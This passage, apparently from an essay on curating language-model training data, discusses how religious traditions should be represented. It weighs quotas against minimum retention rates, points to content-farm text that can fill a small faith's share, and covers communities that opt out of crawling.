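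False or hateful text is a different problem, because a model can easily learn it. The same paper searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions on world religions. On average, about six pages supported the correct answer to each question and none contradicted it. That is reassuring about basic facts, but it is little evidence about contempt or dangerous medical advice. A developer would still need separate filters for those, and should check that attacks on Muslims do not count toward a quota meant for Islam.

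### The difficulty of choosing fair shares

Any quota requires a decision about what is fair, and no option is neutral. Shares based on the web favour groups that publish a lot, shares based on population favour large groups, and shares based on users favour groups that already use chatbots. Few people would want an AI company to decide how much Hindu text a corpus should contain relative to Catholic text.

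A minimum is easier to defend than a target. A developer could promise, for example, that no tradition's retention rate will fall below half the rate for the whole corpus. If the protected traditions made up 5% of the crawl, this would guarantee them 2.5% of the filtered text, so the rule would determine only a small part of the corpus. No one would have to rank the faiths, though someone would still have to decide which groups qualify.

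Setting a minimum can also bring in the wrong text. Al Ghussin and colleagues found 83 combinations of language and region whose documents all came from a single website, typically a multilingual portal or a machine-translated content farm. Text like that could easily meet the minimum for a small faith even if none of its members wrote any of it.

### Communities that would rather stay out

Some communities do not want their text in the training data. These include occult orders with secret rites, and may also include congregations that object to AI on principle and support forums whose members have left a sect and fear exposure. Their refusal is a good reason to leave their text out, even when including it would improve the model.

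A developer who promises to keep a certain share of these communities' pages should count only pages whose owners allow their use. Otherwise, the promise would create pressure to ignore owners who refuse. Auditors should also report text removed at an owner's request separately from text rejected by a classifier, because only the classifier's rejections are evidence about the filter.

The usual way to refuse crawling is a robots.txt file, which lets a website's owner decide for everyone who writes there. A forum's owner may allow crawlers although most members object, and a church that blocks them cannot stop a former member from publishing its rites elsewhere. A model trained without a community's own pages will also learn about it from journalists, critics and people who have left. Some communities will accept that in return for privacy, but developers should explain this before asking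 them to choose.
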